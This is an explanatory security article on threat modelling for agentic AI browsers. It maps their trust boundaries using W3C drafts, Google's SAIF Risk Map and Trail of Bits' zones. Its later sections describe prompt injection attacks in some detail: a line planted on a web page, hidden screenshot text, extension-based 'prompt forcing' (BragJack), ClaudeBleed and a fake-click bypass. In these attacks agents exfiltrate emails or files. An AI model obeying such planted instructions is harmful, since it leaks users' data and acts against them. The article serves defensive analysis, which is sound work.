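# Trust boundaries in agentic AI web browsers: application, browser tools, model, infrastructure and data

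## Agentic browsers, threat models and trust boundaries

An agentic browser is a web browser or browser extension in which a large language model reads web pages and acts on them for the user. Examples include ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Claude for Chrome and Google's Gemini in Chrome. The University of Washington describes a typical use in which someone asks for help with a vacation, and the agent opens tabs to research routes and restaurants, makes reservations and adds the events to the user's calendar. To do this, the agent needs much of the user's access, often including accounts the user is already logged in to. An attacker who can steer the agent gains some of that access.

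*Web User Agents* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, defines a web user agent as any software that interacts with outside websites on behalf of its user. This long-standing category includes browsers, search engines and generative AI systems that perform automated actions. Under the draft, all of them owe the user protection, honesty and loyalty. For example, merely visiting a page must not let that page alter the user's computer, and software that acts automatically must make its actions and their consequences clear. The draft lacks W3C's formal endorsement, but it offers a standard for judging what an agentic browser should prevent.

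To find out how an agentic browser can fail, analysts divide it into parts and examine what passes between them. *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers*, by W3C security lead Onofri (2025), groups the parts into application, model, infrastructure and data, following the Risk Map in Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF).

### One task, step by step

Onofri shows what an AI agent adds by describing three ways to enter Barcelona's public holidays in W3C's human-resources system. A user working by hand opens the Catalan government's website, notes the dates, logs in to the W3C site and types them in. A programmer could write a Python script that downloads the holiday data, extracts the dates, receives the W3C credentials when it runs and enters the holidays. With an AI agent, the user types one sentence asking for the holidays to go into the W3C calendar. The agent opens a browser window, lists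 and parses the holidays, then asks to use the person's credentials to log in inside its own browser.

A programmer fixes the script's steps in advance, whereas the model chooses the agent's steps during the task. Onofri describes two ways that current agents reach the web. The first is to query a search engine and summarise the results, which would be enough to find the dates but not to enter them. The second is to operate a browser environment in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and planning again. In a browser environment, the agent can see the Document Object Model (DOM), which is the browser's live structure of the page, as well as the HTML that the server sent.

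At each turn of the loop, the model receives a chat context made up of instructions, the conversation, page content and the results of earlier actions. The holiday task takes roughly these steps.

| Step | What the agent reads | What it holds | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The user's request | The request and a first plan | Nothing outside its own context |
| Act and observe: find the holidays | The Catalan government's page | The dates, along with the other text on the page | The open tab and, in some products, the browsing history |
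| Plan again | Its record of the task so far | A revised plan: dates found, login needed | Nothing outside its own context |
| Act: log in | The login form and the user's reply to the request for credentials | A live session on the W3C site | The user's login state |
| Act: enter the dates | The calendar and whatever else the logged-in page displays | The session, the dates and the earlier text | Records on W3C's server |
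| Observe: check the entries | The saved calendar | The record of the whole task | Nothing, unless a mistake starts the loop again |

The order of these steps matters for security because the agent reads text from an outside party early on and gains power over the user's account later, when that text is normally still in the chat context. The agent may also have read more of the text than a person would. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers and found that the agents in all of them could read parts of a page outside the visible scroll area.

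The login may interrupt the task less than the example suggests. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), an account of attacks on several products by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that agentic browsers automatically reuse the user's cookies, the stored tokens that keep a person logged in, for the agent's requests. A user who had logged in to the W3C site that morning might never be asked for credentials.

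Onofri also points out that a language model works statistically and does not always give the same result for the same input. A script that entered the right dates yesterday should do so again today if neither website has changed, but an agent's success yesterday is weaker evidence that it will succeed today.

### The four questions of a threat model

A threat model describes a system, what can go wrong with it and what people do about it. Onofri organises the talk around four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant, refined between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, asks people to keep the exact wording because rephrased versions tend to lose nuance or flexibility.

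The question "What are we working on?" limits the analysis to what a team can still change. Shostack warns that "What are we building?" brings in everything that already exists and leads teams to revisit old decisions endlessly. The word "we" also makes people state whose view they are taking. For the holiday task, a browser maker would draw the agent, the tabs and the model. The people who run W3C's human-resources system would draw their own server, and might see the agent as just another logged-in visitor.

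The question "What can go wrong?" uses no technical terms so that both executives and engineers can answer it. For example, the agent could enter the wrong dates or copy personnel data from the calendar page to somewhere it does not belong. Onofri had participants look for answers by playing Elevation of ML, a card game in which players pick a threat card and decide whether the threat poses a relevant risk anywhere on the system diagram.

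A team can answer the question "What are we going to do about it?" by mitigating a risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. A browser maker could eliminate one set of threats by never letting the agent use a logged-in session, but that would make the holiday task impossible. Asking the user to confirm each change to the calendar would mitigate the risk while still allowing the task.

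The question "Did we do a good job?" covers both effectiveness and efficiency. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* uses the wording "a good enough job" instead. Shostack, whose colleagues made the change, accepts that it helps organisations that are just starting but thinks it draws attention away from the long term.

W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft for people who write web specifications, expands the four questions to five. The added question is who may use the system or be affected by it, which covers people who never use the software, such as the colleagues who plan around the calendar in the holiday example. W3C also distinguishes threats from attacks. A threat is a possible event that would do harm, such as a stranger altering the work calendar. An attack is the specific way it happens, such as a sentence on the holiday page that leads the agent to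 alter the calendar.

### Layers, trust boundaries and trust zones

A layer is a group of components of the same kind. Onofri's application, model, infrastructure and data are layers in this sense. Sorting components into layers helps an analyst check that nothing is missing from the diagram, but it does not show which components should trust one another.

A trust boundary is a line where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, so the system needs a check there. W3C describes it as the place where different authorities, privilege levels, responsibilities or assumptions meet. It advises threat modelers to draw the data flows first and then add the boundaries. If no boundary appears, they should ask whether everything in the diagram really has the same privileges or whether something is missing.

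Trail of Bits has a more mechanical rule. In TRAIL, its threat-modelling process, analysts place a trust boundary wherever security controls gate a connection between components, or should do so according to the system's requirements and design. A password check gates the connection between the agent's browser and W3C's human-resources system, so a boundary runs there. The second half of the rule is more useful for agentic browsers because it covers connections where a control is missing. In the products that Trail of Bits attacked, text from an outside page could pass into the chat context without adequate checks, so a boundary belongs there too. Careful analysts may place such a boundary differently because they can disagree about what a design requires.

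A trust zone is a set of components that lie inside the same trust boundaries. Trail of Bits finds four main kinds of zone in a typical agentic browser, and the holiday task touches all of them:

- The chat context includes the software that runs the agent's loop, the conversation history and the agent's local state. The request, the plan and the list of dates are here.
- Third-party servers run the parts of the agent that are not on the user's machine, chiefly the model itself when another company supplies it. Whatever the agent sends there leaves the user's control.
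- Browsing origins are the websites with which the user interacts, each a separate zone with its own private data. W3C's human-resources system is one.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including sites under an attacker's control. The Catalan government's public page fits best here, since it holds nothing private to the user.

Zones and layers divide the same system differently. Onofri's data layer contains outside sources of training data, the training data itself, and a filtering step. Raw text from a stranger's website and a filtered training set do not deserve the same trust, and the filter controls the connection between them. Under Trail of Bits' rule, a boundary therefore runs through the layer. Conversely, a single zone may contain parts of the model and infrastructure layers if one company supplies the model and runs its servers.

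Once the boundaries are in place, Trail of Bits pairs each important connection with the people who could misuse it and calls these pairs "threat actor paths". In the holiday task, one path pairs a person who can edit the holiday page with the connection between that page and the chat context. Another pairs an employee of the model supplier with the connection that carries the chat context to the supplier's servers. The same personnel data might leak in either case, but the two people have different powers and call for different controls.

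### The boundaries in an ordinary browser

Browsers had trust boundaries long before they had agents. W3C's draft Threat Model for the Web describes these boundaries at several levels of detail. Its top-level model uses two kinds of boundary to separate four active parts: the user, the remote website, the browser and the "document / origin execution context", the environment where a loaded page runs its scripts.

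The web user agent boundary surrounds the browser and the pages running inside it, leaving the user and remote websites outside. Within the browser, web context isolation boundaries separate the contexts of different pages. W3C treats these as a family of boundaries because a more detailed model may distinguish isolation by website, by browsing mode or by sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach on the computer).

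One of the more detailed models in the same draft divides the browser into processes. A privileged process manages the windows, mediates permissions and brokers access to sensitive resources such as the cookie and password databases. Content processes parse web pages and run their scripts, and they are sandboxed to limit the damage if a malicious page takes one over. W3C concludes that a security check in the privileged process is not equivalent to the same check in a content process, where hostile code may already be running.

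Browsers usually separate websites by origin, which Barth (2011), in *The Web Origin Concept*, describes as the scope of authority or privilege that user agents commonly apply. An origin consists of the scheme, host and port of a web address, and two addresses share an origin only if all three match. In an example from W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, a page fetched from example.com over unencrypted HTTP, on port 80, cannot access the contents of a page from the same host over HTTPS, on port 443, because the scheme and port differ.

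The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one origin's scripts from reading another origin's data. It is meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions elsewhere. W3C cautions that "there is no single same-origin policy", because the details differ between browser interfaces. For example, a page may display an image from another origin, but according to web.dev's *same origin policy*, the page's scripts may not read the image's data.

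Cookies are the main reason the policy matters so much. A cookie is data that a server stores in the browser. It lets the server maintain a continuous session over a protocol that otherwise has almost no memory (van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026, *Cookies*). After the user logs in to the human-resources system, the server can set a cookie that identifies the session. The browser returns it with later requests, and the server answers them as coming from that user.

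Now suppose a malicious page is open in another tab and its script sends a request to the human-resources system. Depending on the cookie settings, the browser may attach the user's cookie to this request too. The reply would then contain the user's own data, as PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* describes, but the same-origin policy prevents the script from reading it.

Even in an ordinary browser, the same-origin policy stops a script from reading another origin's data but does not stop the request from being sent, as Copes stresses in *Browser security boundaries*. Attackers exploit this gap with cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the browser send an unwanted command under the user's session. Websites need separate defences against it.

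### An agent between two origins

The holiday task carries data from one origin to another. The same-origin policy restricts scripts in web pages, so no browser rule stops a person from copying the dates by hand. An agent operating the browser for that person can also move the data between origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner acknowledge that an agent may need to see across origins to be fully useful, but in four of the seven browsers they studied, this access met the conditions for a cross-origin attack.

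The top-level model in W3C's draft has no separate element for a language model, so it doesn't show which side of the isolation boundaries an agent belongs on. The agent has access like that of the privileged browser, but it also takes in text from untrusted pages, as the sandboxed processes do. If the browser's code withholds other tabs from the agent, that restriction holds whatever the model produces, but a restriction the model has only learned to follow fails if the training does. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider the second kind more worrying. They could not always tell from their tests which kind they had encountered.

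Attackers usually turn an agent's access against its user through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content the model will read so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. Trail of Bits holds that language models cannot distinguish data from instructions. Onofri makes the milder claim that they cannot always distinguish legitimate from malicious input. In the holiday task, someone able to edit the Catalan page could add a line telling the agent, once it has logged in, to copy the user's personnel record into a form on another site. The same-origin policy would not block this line because it is ordinary text and contains no script.

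## The four layers and the browser tools between them

A line planted on the Catalan page does no harm until a browser fetches it, a model processes it and the browser carries out the model's resulting instructions. Onofri's diagram has boxes for the browser and the model, as well as for the computers and training data behind the model. Most of the boxes come from Google's SAIF Risk Map, which covers AI development in general, so some fit a browser better than others.

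### The components of the SAIF Risk Map

Google's *SAIF risk map components* sorts twelve components into data, infrastructure, model and application layers. Data has its own layer because training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, from examples, whereas programmers write the rules of ordinary software. Google therefore considers an attack on the weights potentially as damaging as an attack on a program's code.

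The data layer begins with sources such as databases, scraped websites and sensors. Filtering and processing clean and label the raw data, remove duplicates and sometimes add synthetic examples. The result is the training data, which is used to adjust the model's weights.

Infrastructure covers the code, processes and machines that turn data into a working model. Model code defines the architecture. Framework code carries out the calculations and is needed both to train the model and to run it. Google also includes training, tuning and evaluation in infrastructure. Tuning adapts an existing model to a particular task, and evaluation tests a model on new data, both during training and afterwards. The other two components are storage, which holds the training data and saved copies of the model, and serving, which makes the model available to products.

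The model layer contains the model, which Google defines as a pairing of code and weights, and two sets of filters. Input handling screens anything from the user or elsewhere outside the trusted system, and output handling screens what the model produces.

The application layer has two components. The application is the product that uses the model, and the agent is a service, program or additional model that the application or model calls to complete a specific task. Google also says that people sometimes call an application an agent if it can use tools for its user. In that sense the agent is the whole browser that enters the holidays, whereas the component on the map is closer to the tool that fills in the form. Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, a guided tour of the same diagram, avoids some of this confusion by calling the component "agent/plugin".

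Google distinguishes model creators, who train models, from model consumers, who build products on them. Many consumers use a model on another company's servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Storing and serving the model are then mainly the creator's concern, but a browser maker that stores or serves its own copy faces the same risks as a creator.

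The map, read from data to application, follows a model from production to use. By the time someone asks for the Barcelona holidays, the developer has normally finished gathering the data and training the model. The serving infrastructure, the model and the application then carry out the task. A fault in the training data can still affect the result through the model's weights, which the developer fixed earlier.

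### How Onofri adapts the map

Onofri keeps the four layers and changes some of the boxes. He separates model storage from data storage, and evaluation from training and tuning. He leaves out input and output handling, and adds a box labelled "Browser / Search + Open / Agents" between the application and the model, with the web outside the system. On his final slide, he labels this box "Web Browser".

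Simpler uses of a language model don't need this box. Onofri uses a classification from Lanham's book *AI Agents in Action*, which starts with direct use, where a model answers from its training alone. An agent proxy writes a prompt for another AI, such as an image generator. An agent can call plugins and APIs, for example to look up the weather. An autonomous agent interprets the task, makes a plan and carries it out step by step. Several specialised agents may also work together. The holiday task needs an autonomous agent with tools that can open a page and fill in a form.

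Onofri asks threat modelers to watch three points where something outside connects to the system:

- User input enters through the application. The request to add the Barcelona holidays arrives here.
- Other agents or plugins can supply input and receive output. If a calendar plugin entered the dates, it would receive them from the agent and return a confirmation.
- External sources, chiefly the web, supply what the agent reads. The Catalan page is one.

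The slides name these connections and the components, but leave the analyst to add the trust boundaries.

The label on the new box covers both ways agents reach the web, although they expose the user to very different risks. An agent that only queries a search engine through an API has no page to click on and no login. An attacker could still get text into the search results, but the damage would depend on what other tools and data the application had given the model. The slides don't explain "Open", but it presumably means fetching a page from the search results.

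A browser environment also lets the agent act on a page. Onofri notes that a programmer scripting the holiday task can use Playwright, which controls a real browser from Python, to avoid trouble with web application firewalls (filters that block suspicious traffic) and to make logging in easier. An AI agent gains the same advantages because its requests look more like those of an ordinary visitor and it can keep a session open while it works.

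A search-only agent thus needs a check on the outgoing query and the returned text. An agent with a browser also needs a check on every click, keystroke and form submission. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that even products with a browser environment differ widely in their design decisions about how agents interact with web content. Two products that look identical on Onofri's diagram may therefore give an attacker very different opportunities.

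### Filters and user data on the map

Google puts input and output handling in the model layer and lists input validation and sanitization among its model controls. This suits a company that runs its own model and can put filters beside it. A browser maker that uses another company's model through an API has to run its own filters before the request leaves its software and after the reply returns, so those filters are application code. Google's tour of the map is not entirely consistent on this point, since it recommends input filtering at the application level to prevent attackers from overloading a model.

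Checking an action also requires more context than checking text. A filter can search a reply for private data without knowing much about the browser, but whether it is safe to click "Save" depends on which site is open, whether the user is logged in and what the user asked for. The browser has direct access to the address and login state, while a filter attached to the model has only what the application sends it. Google's output handling would therefore lack information it needs if it were moved into a browser unchanged.

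The word "data" is easier to misread. Google means training data, whereas someone using a browser is more likely to think of cookies, passwords and browsing history. W3C's detailed browser model has one store for the user's profile, including browsing history and references to saved credentials, and another for the permissions granted to websites and extensions. A third store holds cookies and cached responses, and a fourth holds data that websites save through the browser. W3C draws one boundary around profile and policy state and another around site data.

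The SAIF map has no component for any of these stores. Its storage component covers training data and models, so the session cookie for W3C's human-resources system is not part of Google's infrastructure layer either. A team that took the layer names literally could examine the whole training pipeline without checking whether the agent can use that cookie.

User data can still enter the data layer later. Google's *Focus on Agents*, an extension of the Risk Map, warns that companies may retain conversations for retraining. If the holiday agent had read the user's personnel record into its chat context, the record could become training data for a future model.

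### Why the browser tools need their own boundary

Browser tools are the functions an agent uses to read and act on the web. Trail of Bits lists fetching pages, reading files, accessing history, making HTTP requests and interacting with the DOM. On Google's map, these functions most closely match the agent or plugin component in the application layer. Their code may belong there, but that placement doesn't show who controls each part of a tool call. The model chooses the action, the browser performs it with the user's access, and a website controls much of what comes back.

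W3C's browser model includes a process for privileged extensions and internal pages, and a boundary separates it from the rest of the browser. This process is another possible place for an agent supplied as an extension. Putting the agent there does not settle the problem, because the extension may send page content to a model on another company's servers and receive instructions from it.

Trail of Bits observes that every tool creates data transfers between trust zones. When the holiday agent reads the Catalan page, text passes from the external network into the chat context. When it fills in the form, dates pass from the chat context to W3C's website. Both transfers need controls, so by Trail of Bits' rule for drawing boundaries, each crosses a trust boundary, even if the application's programmers wrote both tools in the same file.

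The browser-tool execution boundary is where the model's output becomes a browser action and page content returns to the model. Before an action, the browser's code can compare the destination with a list of permitted sites or ask the user for approval. When content returns, the code can withhold parts of the page or mark them as coming from an outside source. The model may still treat marked text as instructions, which makes the checks before an action more important.

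The boundary also separates a component that may respond differently to the same input from code that can apply a fixed rule. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the draft minutes of a discussion among web developers and browser specialists, records one participant's concern that the agent and the user agent were merging. He proposed keeping them separate, which he argued could be "a good way to enforce deterministic things on a nondeterministic system."

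Another participant sketched rules in which a fixed "outer envelope" would limit the sites on which the agent could act for a given request, and where it could paste data or fill in passwords and card details. Defences in the model might then be enough for some of the remaining actions. For the holiday task, the envelope could contain only the Catalan website and W3C's system. If the planted line led the model to propose sending the personnel record to another site, the browser would block it.

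The proposal met reasonable objections. An attack can stay inside the envelope, for example when a shop uses prompt injection to sell an agent a slightly more expensive product within the user's price limit. Because many people use the same agent, one successful trick could work on all of them. The participant who had suggested the envelope agreed, but was less worried by an overpriced sweater than by a merchant who could read the user's email. Similarly, the holiday agent needs permission to edit the calendar, so a list of allowed sites would not stop it from entering false dates.

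Someone else pointed out that an agent can click "yes" when a website asks for confirmation. A confirmation that protects the user from the agent therefore has to appear somewhere the agent cannot click. One speaker thought it "silly" for a user agent to defend people from their own browser, and wanted to decide on the threat model first. This objection is strongest if the agent is another trusted part of the browser, but weakens once the agent has read a stranger's page, because the browser maker no longer controls everything that influences the agent's next action.

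### Google's map for agents

*Focus on Agents* shows the parts of a working agent, most of which the original map groups into the application and model layers. The application collects the user's commands and other context, such as the contents of recently opened documents. A perception component processes these inputs before they reach the model. Google considers this step critical for security because the component must distinguish the user's commands from untrusted data. The software then builds a single structured prompt from the user's query, the context and the system instructions, which set out the agent's abilities and permissions.

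The reasoning core consists of one or more models that turn the prompt into a plan and a sequence of tool calls, often revising the plan as results arrive. Orchestration coordinates the resources around it:

- Memory keeps information across interactions. Malicious text that enters memory can affect later tasks.
- Tools are the external APIs and services through which the agent acts.
- Retrieved content gives the agent knowledge beyond its training. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
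- Auxiliary models can perform supporting jobs, such as checking for unsafe output.

Response rendering formats the agent's output for the user's application. Google treats it as a security boundary because an application that displays unsanitised output might run an attacker's code or leak data.

This extension solves several problems with the original map. It places the separation of commands from data in perception, before the reasoning core, so a browser maker can work on it. The chat context, which had no component in the original map, is now represented by the structured prompt, and tools are separate from the application that calls them.

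Google's agent map still describes a general agent better than a browser agent. It defines tools as external services, but an agentic browser's most important tool is the user's own browser, already logged in to some websites. It describes RAG content as curated, but a page from an unknown website is hardly that. Response rendering covers output sent to the user's screen, but when a browser agent clicks "Save", its output goes to a website. The map also has no component for cookies.

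A Google white paper has a similar diagram, in which perception performs "input transformation" and rendering performs "output transformation". Shostack + Friends' *Google's approach to AI Agents* describes the white paper as a high-level threat model, though Google does not label it as one, and as an example of a generic template. A browser maker would still have to add its own tools, and the access each one has, to that template.

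### The holiday task on both maps

Onofri uses the holiday task to explain what agents do, but he does not assign the parts of the task to components. The placements in this table are inferences from his diagram and Google's definitions.

| Part of the task | Onofri's diagram and the original SAIF map | Google's agent map |
|---|---|---|
| The request to add the holidays | User input to the application | User query |
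| The browser maker's instructions to the agent | Application; no separate component | System instructions |
| The program that runs the agent's loop | Application | Orchestration |
| The chat context, including the dates and page text | Application; no separate component | Structured prompt, with some information possibly in memory |
| A filter that looks for planted instructions | Input handling in SAIF's model layer; no box in Onofri's diagram | Perception, possibly with an auxiliary model |
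| The model that plans the next step | Model | Reasoning core |
| The functions that open, read, click and type | Onofri's browser box; SAIF's agent or plugin | Tools, though Google describes external services |
| The Catalan government's page | Web, outside the system | Outside; its text arrives as context or a tool result |
| W3C's human-resources system | Web, outside the system | Outside; the agent acts on it through tools |
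| The W3C session cookie and the browsing history | No component; closest to Onofri's browser box | No component |
| The message that says the dates are in the calendar | Output handling in SAIF, then the application | Response rendering |
| The servers that run the model and the stored copy of its weights | Infrastructure | Behind the reasoning core; not shown separately |
| The documents and examples used to train the model | Data | Not shown |

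Neither of Google's maps includes the session cookie, but the agent could not change the calendar without it or another way to log in. The agent map is more useful for following the task step by step. A browser maker that trains its own model would still need the original map for the data and infrastructure at the bottom of the table.

### The card game and its threats

Onofri's card game, Elevation of ML, sorts threats into output, input, model and dataset. It appears to be Elevation of MLsec, which has the same four categories. Agile Stationery's *Elevation of Machine Learning (ML) Security Card Game* credits that 68-card game to Elias Brattli Sørensen, who was inspired by Shostack's Elevation of Privilege. The cards draw on a risk analysis by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. The game reduces the ten components in that analysis to four suits, such as the dataset suit, which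 combines raw data, training data and the assembly of datasets. Kantega, a Norwegian software company, says it chose the risks that suited the game and does not offer the deck as a complete account of the institute's work.

A player in Onofri's session scores a point for each relevant threat they find on the diagram. Others can join in, and Onofri encourages them to suggest mitigations too. His worked example is system prompt leakage, in which a model reveals its developer's instructions. The next slide shows someone obtaining a system prompt just by asking for it.

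His last slide lists eleven threats beside the diagram but doesn't explain where each belongs on it. The examples and locations below are inferences, guided where possible by Google's descriptions of similar risks.

| Threat on the slide | Example in the holiday task | Likely location |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A line on the Catalan page redirects the agent | Web content passing through browser tools to the model |
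| Adversarial input | An altered image makes the model misread a date | Model |
| System prompt leakage | The agent reveals the browser maker's instructions | Model output |
| Leak of sensitive data | The agent sends the personnel record to another site | Model and browser tools |
| Insecure output handling | The browser acts on a command without checking it | Between the model and browser tools |
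| Misinformation | The agent reports the wrong holidays | Model |
| Denial of service | Excessive requests make the agent unavailable | Application |
| Model theft through use | A competitor uses many queries to reconstruct the model | Application |
| Direct model theft | An intruder copies the weights | Model storage or serving |
| Runtime model poisoning | An intruder alters the model while it is in service | Serving |
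| Web application, API or protocol vulnerabilities | An ordinary software flaw exposes the calendar | Application, browser or website |

Nothing on Onofri's list specifically covers an unwanted action, such as deleting a colleague's calendar entry, although prompt injection or insecure output handling could cause one. Google's own map includes this risk as "rogue actions". Onofri's list also omits poisoned training data, although the game has a dataset suit. These omissions show a limit of the game, because its suits describe a machine-learning system and none is devoted to what software does with the model's output. They do not show that Onofri considers the threats unimportant, since the slide is only an example and he tells players that there are no right or wrong answers.

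### Later work at W3C and the Coalition for Secure AI

W3C's work on AI in browsers began with a wider range of products. In June, Onofri (2025) listed four scenarios in *Work Item*: AI that websites access through a browser API, AI in the browser or an extension, agents such as OpenAI's Operator, and an "agentic web" in which agents communicate through protocols. Tom Jones had already written a threat model for the first scenario.

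A week later, Jones (2025) decided to rework it after examining Gemini Nano in Chrome. He explained that the difference was where the AI engine ran. Microsoft's Copilot could run inside or outside the browser, and he was unsure whether one threat model should cover both. The four layers apply wherever the engine runs, but the trust zones change. If the model runs on the user's computer, it is also stored and served there, and the chat context need not go to another company. Jones also expected users to find the context extremely difficult to understand, let alone control.

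On 11 September, Onofri (2025) announced that he had started writing a threat model for agentic browsers to accompany the talk. Later that month, Ran (2025) suggested that this threat model and the earlier one for AI could become joint work with a proposed W3C group on AI and the web. Jones later asked whether WebMCP, a proposed web interface that AI agents could use, needed its own threat model, warning that it could make any compliant browser a privacy and security "nightmare". By the end of March, Onofri (2026) was organising a threat-modelling session for WebMCP. On his diagram, it would add another route between the model and a website, beside search and ordinary browser control.

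On 16 September 2025, OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced that Google had given SAIF data, including the Risk Map, to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project with more than 40 partners. CoSAI maintains the map in a public repository of security tools and plans to keep updating and expanding it. A separate workstream is developing design patterns and updated threat models for agentic systems. Onofri posted his slides five days before the announcement, so his diagram reflects Google's version, and its components may no longer match CoSAI's current map.

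## What the application layer exposes

The application layer is the code that collects the user's request, adds context, connects plugins and displays the result. In the holiday task, it combines the user's sentence about Barcelona with text from the open page and later reports that the dates are in the calendar. Attackers can reach it through the request and its context, the assistant's panel, third-party tools and the display of the output.

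Some flaws at these points are ordinary programming mistakes that a company can patch. Others can be exploited only because a language model interprets text, so a patch to the application may limit the harm without removing the cause. If an attack would still work with a conventional program in the model's place, the flaw it exploits is an ordinary one.

### The request and its context

The application handles the user's request, the system instructions and the Catalan page separately before joining them into one prompt, so it can label each with its source. If it doesn't, a sentence from the page can look just like one from the user, and the model has no way to tell them apart.

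Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes prompt injection attacks on two competing browsers. In Comet, text that a person could not see in a screenshot still reached the model as part of the prompt. In Fellou, the attack began when the browser navigated to a website. Neither attack would work on a conventional program, which would not treat the words on a page as a command. However, the application's programmers can at least keep text from different sources separate and tell the model where each piece came from.

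The application can also lose track of where text came from while the user is typing. In 2025, SecurityWeek reported on an attack that the browser-security firm LayerX called Man-in-the-Prompt. A chatbot's input box is usually part of the web page, so a browser extension that can run scripts on the page can read the box or write in it. LayerX tested the method on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek. Marking sources would not help here, because the application would label the attacker's words as the user's.

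### Malicious extensions and the assistant's panel

An assistant in a browser often has two parts. A page on the vendor's website communicates with the model, while a privileged component in the browser opens tabs, reads pages and takes screenshots. If the privileged component accepts commands from any script on the vendor's page, another extension may be able to insert a script there and take control of the component.

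In September 2026, Gal Weizman of the security firm Forever Security demonstrated attacks of this kind, called BragJack, on five products. The user must already have installed a malicious extension, but the consultancy Ankura (2026) notes that the attack needs no further interaction. The extension uses permissions that ad blockers also commonly have, which let it change pages and network requests, according to Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*.

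In Chrome, the extension weakened the protections on the built-in Gemini web app and hijacked one of the scripts the app loads. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* explains that the researchers could then send Chrome the commands that normally come from Gemini. In Comet, the agent trusted several Perplexity domains, including a test site with weaker protection than the main site. The extension stopped the test site from redirecting there, inserted a script and gave the agent instructions. In the demonstration, the agent summarised the user's five latest emails and sent the summary to another address.

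Edge's agent has separate Think and Do modes. Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) reports that Weizman bypassed this separation by exploiting a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of two operations. He injected a prompt as the browser changed modes, then restored the agent's ability to act.

| Product | What the extension could reach or do | Public identifier and severity out of 10 | Fix | Reward |
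|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Local files, page content, screenshots and possibly the camera and microphone | CVE-2026-0628, 8.8 | Chrome 143.0.7499.192, January 2026 | $7,000 |
| Comet | The agent, browsing history, local files and screenshots | None assigned | No version given | $7,000 |
| Copilot in Edge | Make the agent act in the browser | CVE-2026-55945, 4.2 | Edge 150.0.4078.48, July 2026 | $5,000 |
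| Opera Neon | Emails and other data shown to the agent | None assigned | No version given | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Emails and other data shown to the agent | None assigned | No version given | $600 |

Ankura says the vendors have patched the flaws, although the published accounts list fixed versions only for Chrome and Edge. Ankura and Clubic disagree about which attack used a marketing page. Ankura says a trusted marketing page let the attacker pass prompts to Claude in Chrome, while Clubic places one in the Edge attack. None of the accounts reports an attack on real users.

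Weizman calls the method "prompt forcing" because the attacker gives the agent a complete prompt instead of hiding instructions in something it reads. In Chrome, the extension could even issue browser commands without the model. In Comet, the model interpreted the forced prompt, but nothing indicated that it came from anyone except the user. Both attacks relied on ordinary flaws in how the software authenticates commands, so better resistance to planted text on web pages would not have stopped them.

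Even without an agent, an extension that can change every page can read the user's email in an open tab. In Chrome and Comet, the agent added access to local files. An agent can also turn permission for one website into access to others, as Claude for Chrome had shown earlier in the year.

The need for a malicious extension makes the attack harder, but attackers can get such extensions installed. In *AiFrame*, Zargarov found 30 related extensions posing as AI assistants, with more than 260,000 users between them. The Chrome Web Store had featured several. After installation, the operators could use a remote server to change how the extensions behaved. The extensions collected page content but did not hijack a built-in agent.

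An attacker may not need an extension if the vendor's own page has a flaw. VPN Central's *Agentic AI browsers open a new path for prompt injection* reports that Varonis, a data-security firm, tested a case in which a script flaw on a trusted domain let an attacker call one of Comet's tools and read a local file.

### The Claude for Chrome case

LayerX found a flaw, which it called ClaudeBleed, in Claude for Chrome. The extension trusted messages from the claude.ai origin without checking which script had sent them, so another extension with no special permissions could run a script on the page and send Claude any prompt, including requests to act on Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. Security researchers call this a confused-deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of the wrong caller.

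LayerX reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 April 2026. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic issued a fix on 6 May, which LayerX considered only partial. Anthropic had limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Three were practice prompts and three used DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

In July, Manifold Security showed that another extension could still start these tasks. Claude for Chrome listened for a click on a particular button on claude.ai but did not check the browser's flag that distinguishes real clicks from scripted ones. An extension able to run a script on that site could choose a task, create the button and click it. The user still had to approve the task in the default mode, but the task ran without a prompt if "Act without asking" was switched on.

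According to The Hacker News (2026), Manifold reported the problem on 21 May and Anthropic acknowledged it the next day. Anthropic then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying trust problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said remained open pending a complete fix. The internal report covering that fix was marked resolved before 9 June, but Manifold found the same code in the version released on 7 July. The Hacker News unpacked that version and confirmed the finding. It found no patch or public response from Anthropic as of 14 July.

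Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* points out that the list of tasks limited what a caller could request but not who could call. The list was still an improvement, since an attacker could no longer write the prompt. Manifold classifies the remaining flaw as indirect prompt injection, but it seems closer to cross-site request forgery because the attacker makes trusted software send a predefined command. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* likewise describes the failure in terms of fake clicks. Manifold reproduced it with Opus, Sonnet and Fable, which also suggests that changing the model would not help.

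Manifold proposes a one-line fix that rejects clicks made by scripts. That would block the method it demonstrated, but an extension that can redraw the page might still place the button where the user is about to click. A stronger fix would stop other extensions from creating a button that Claude accepts.

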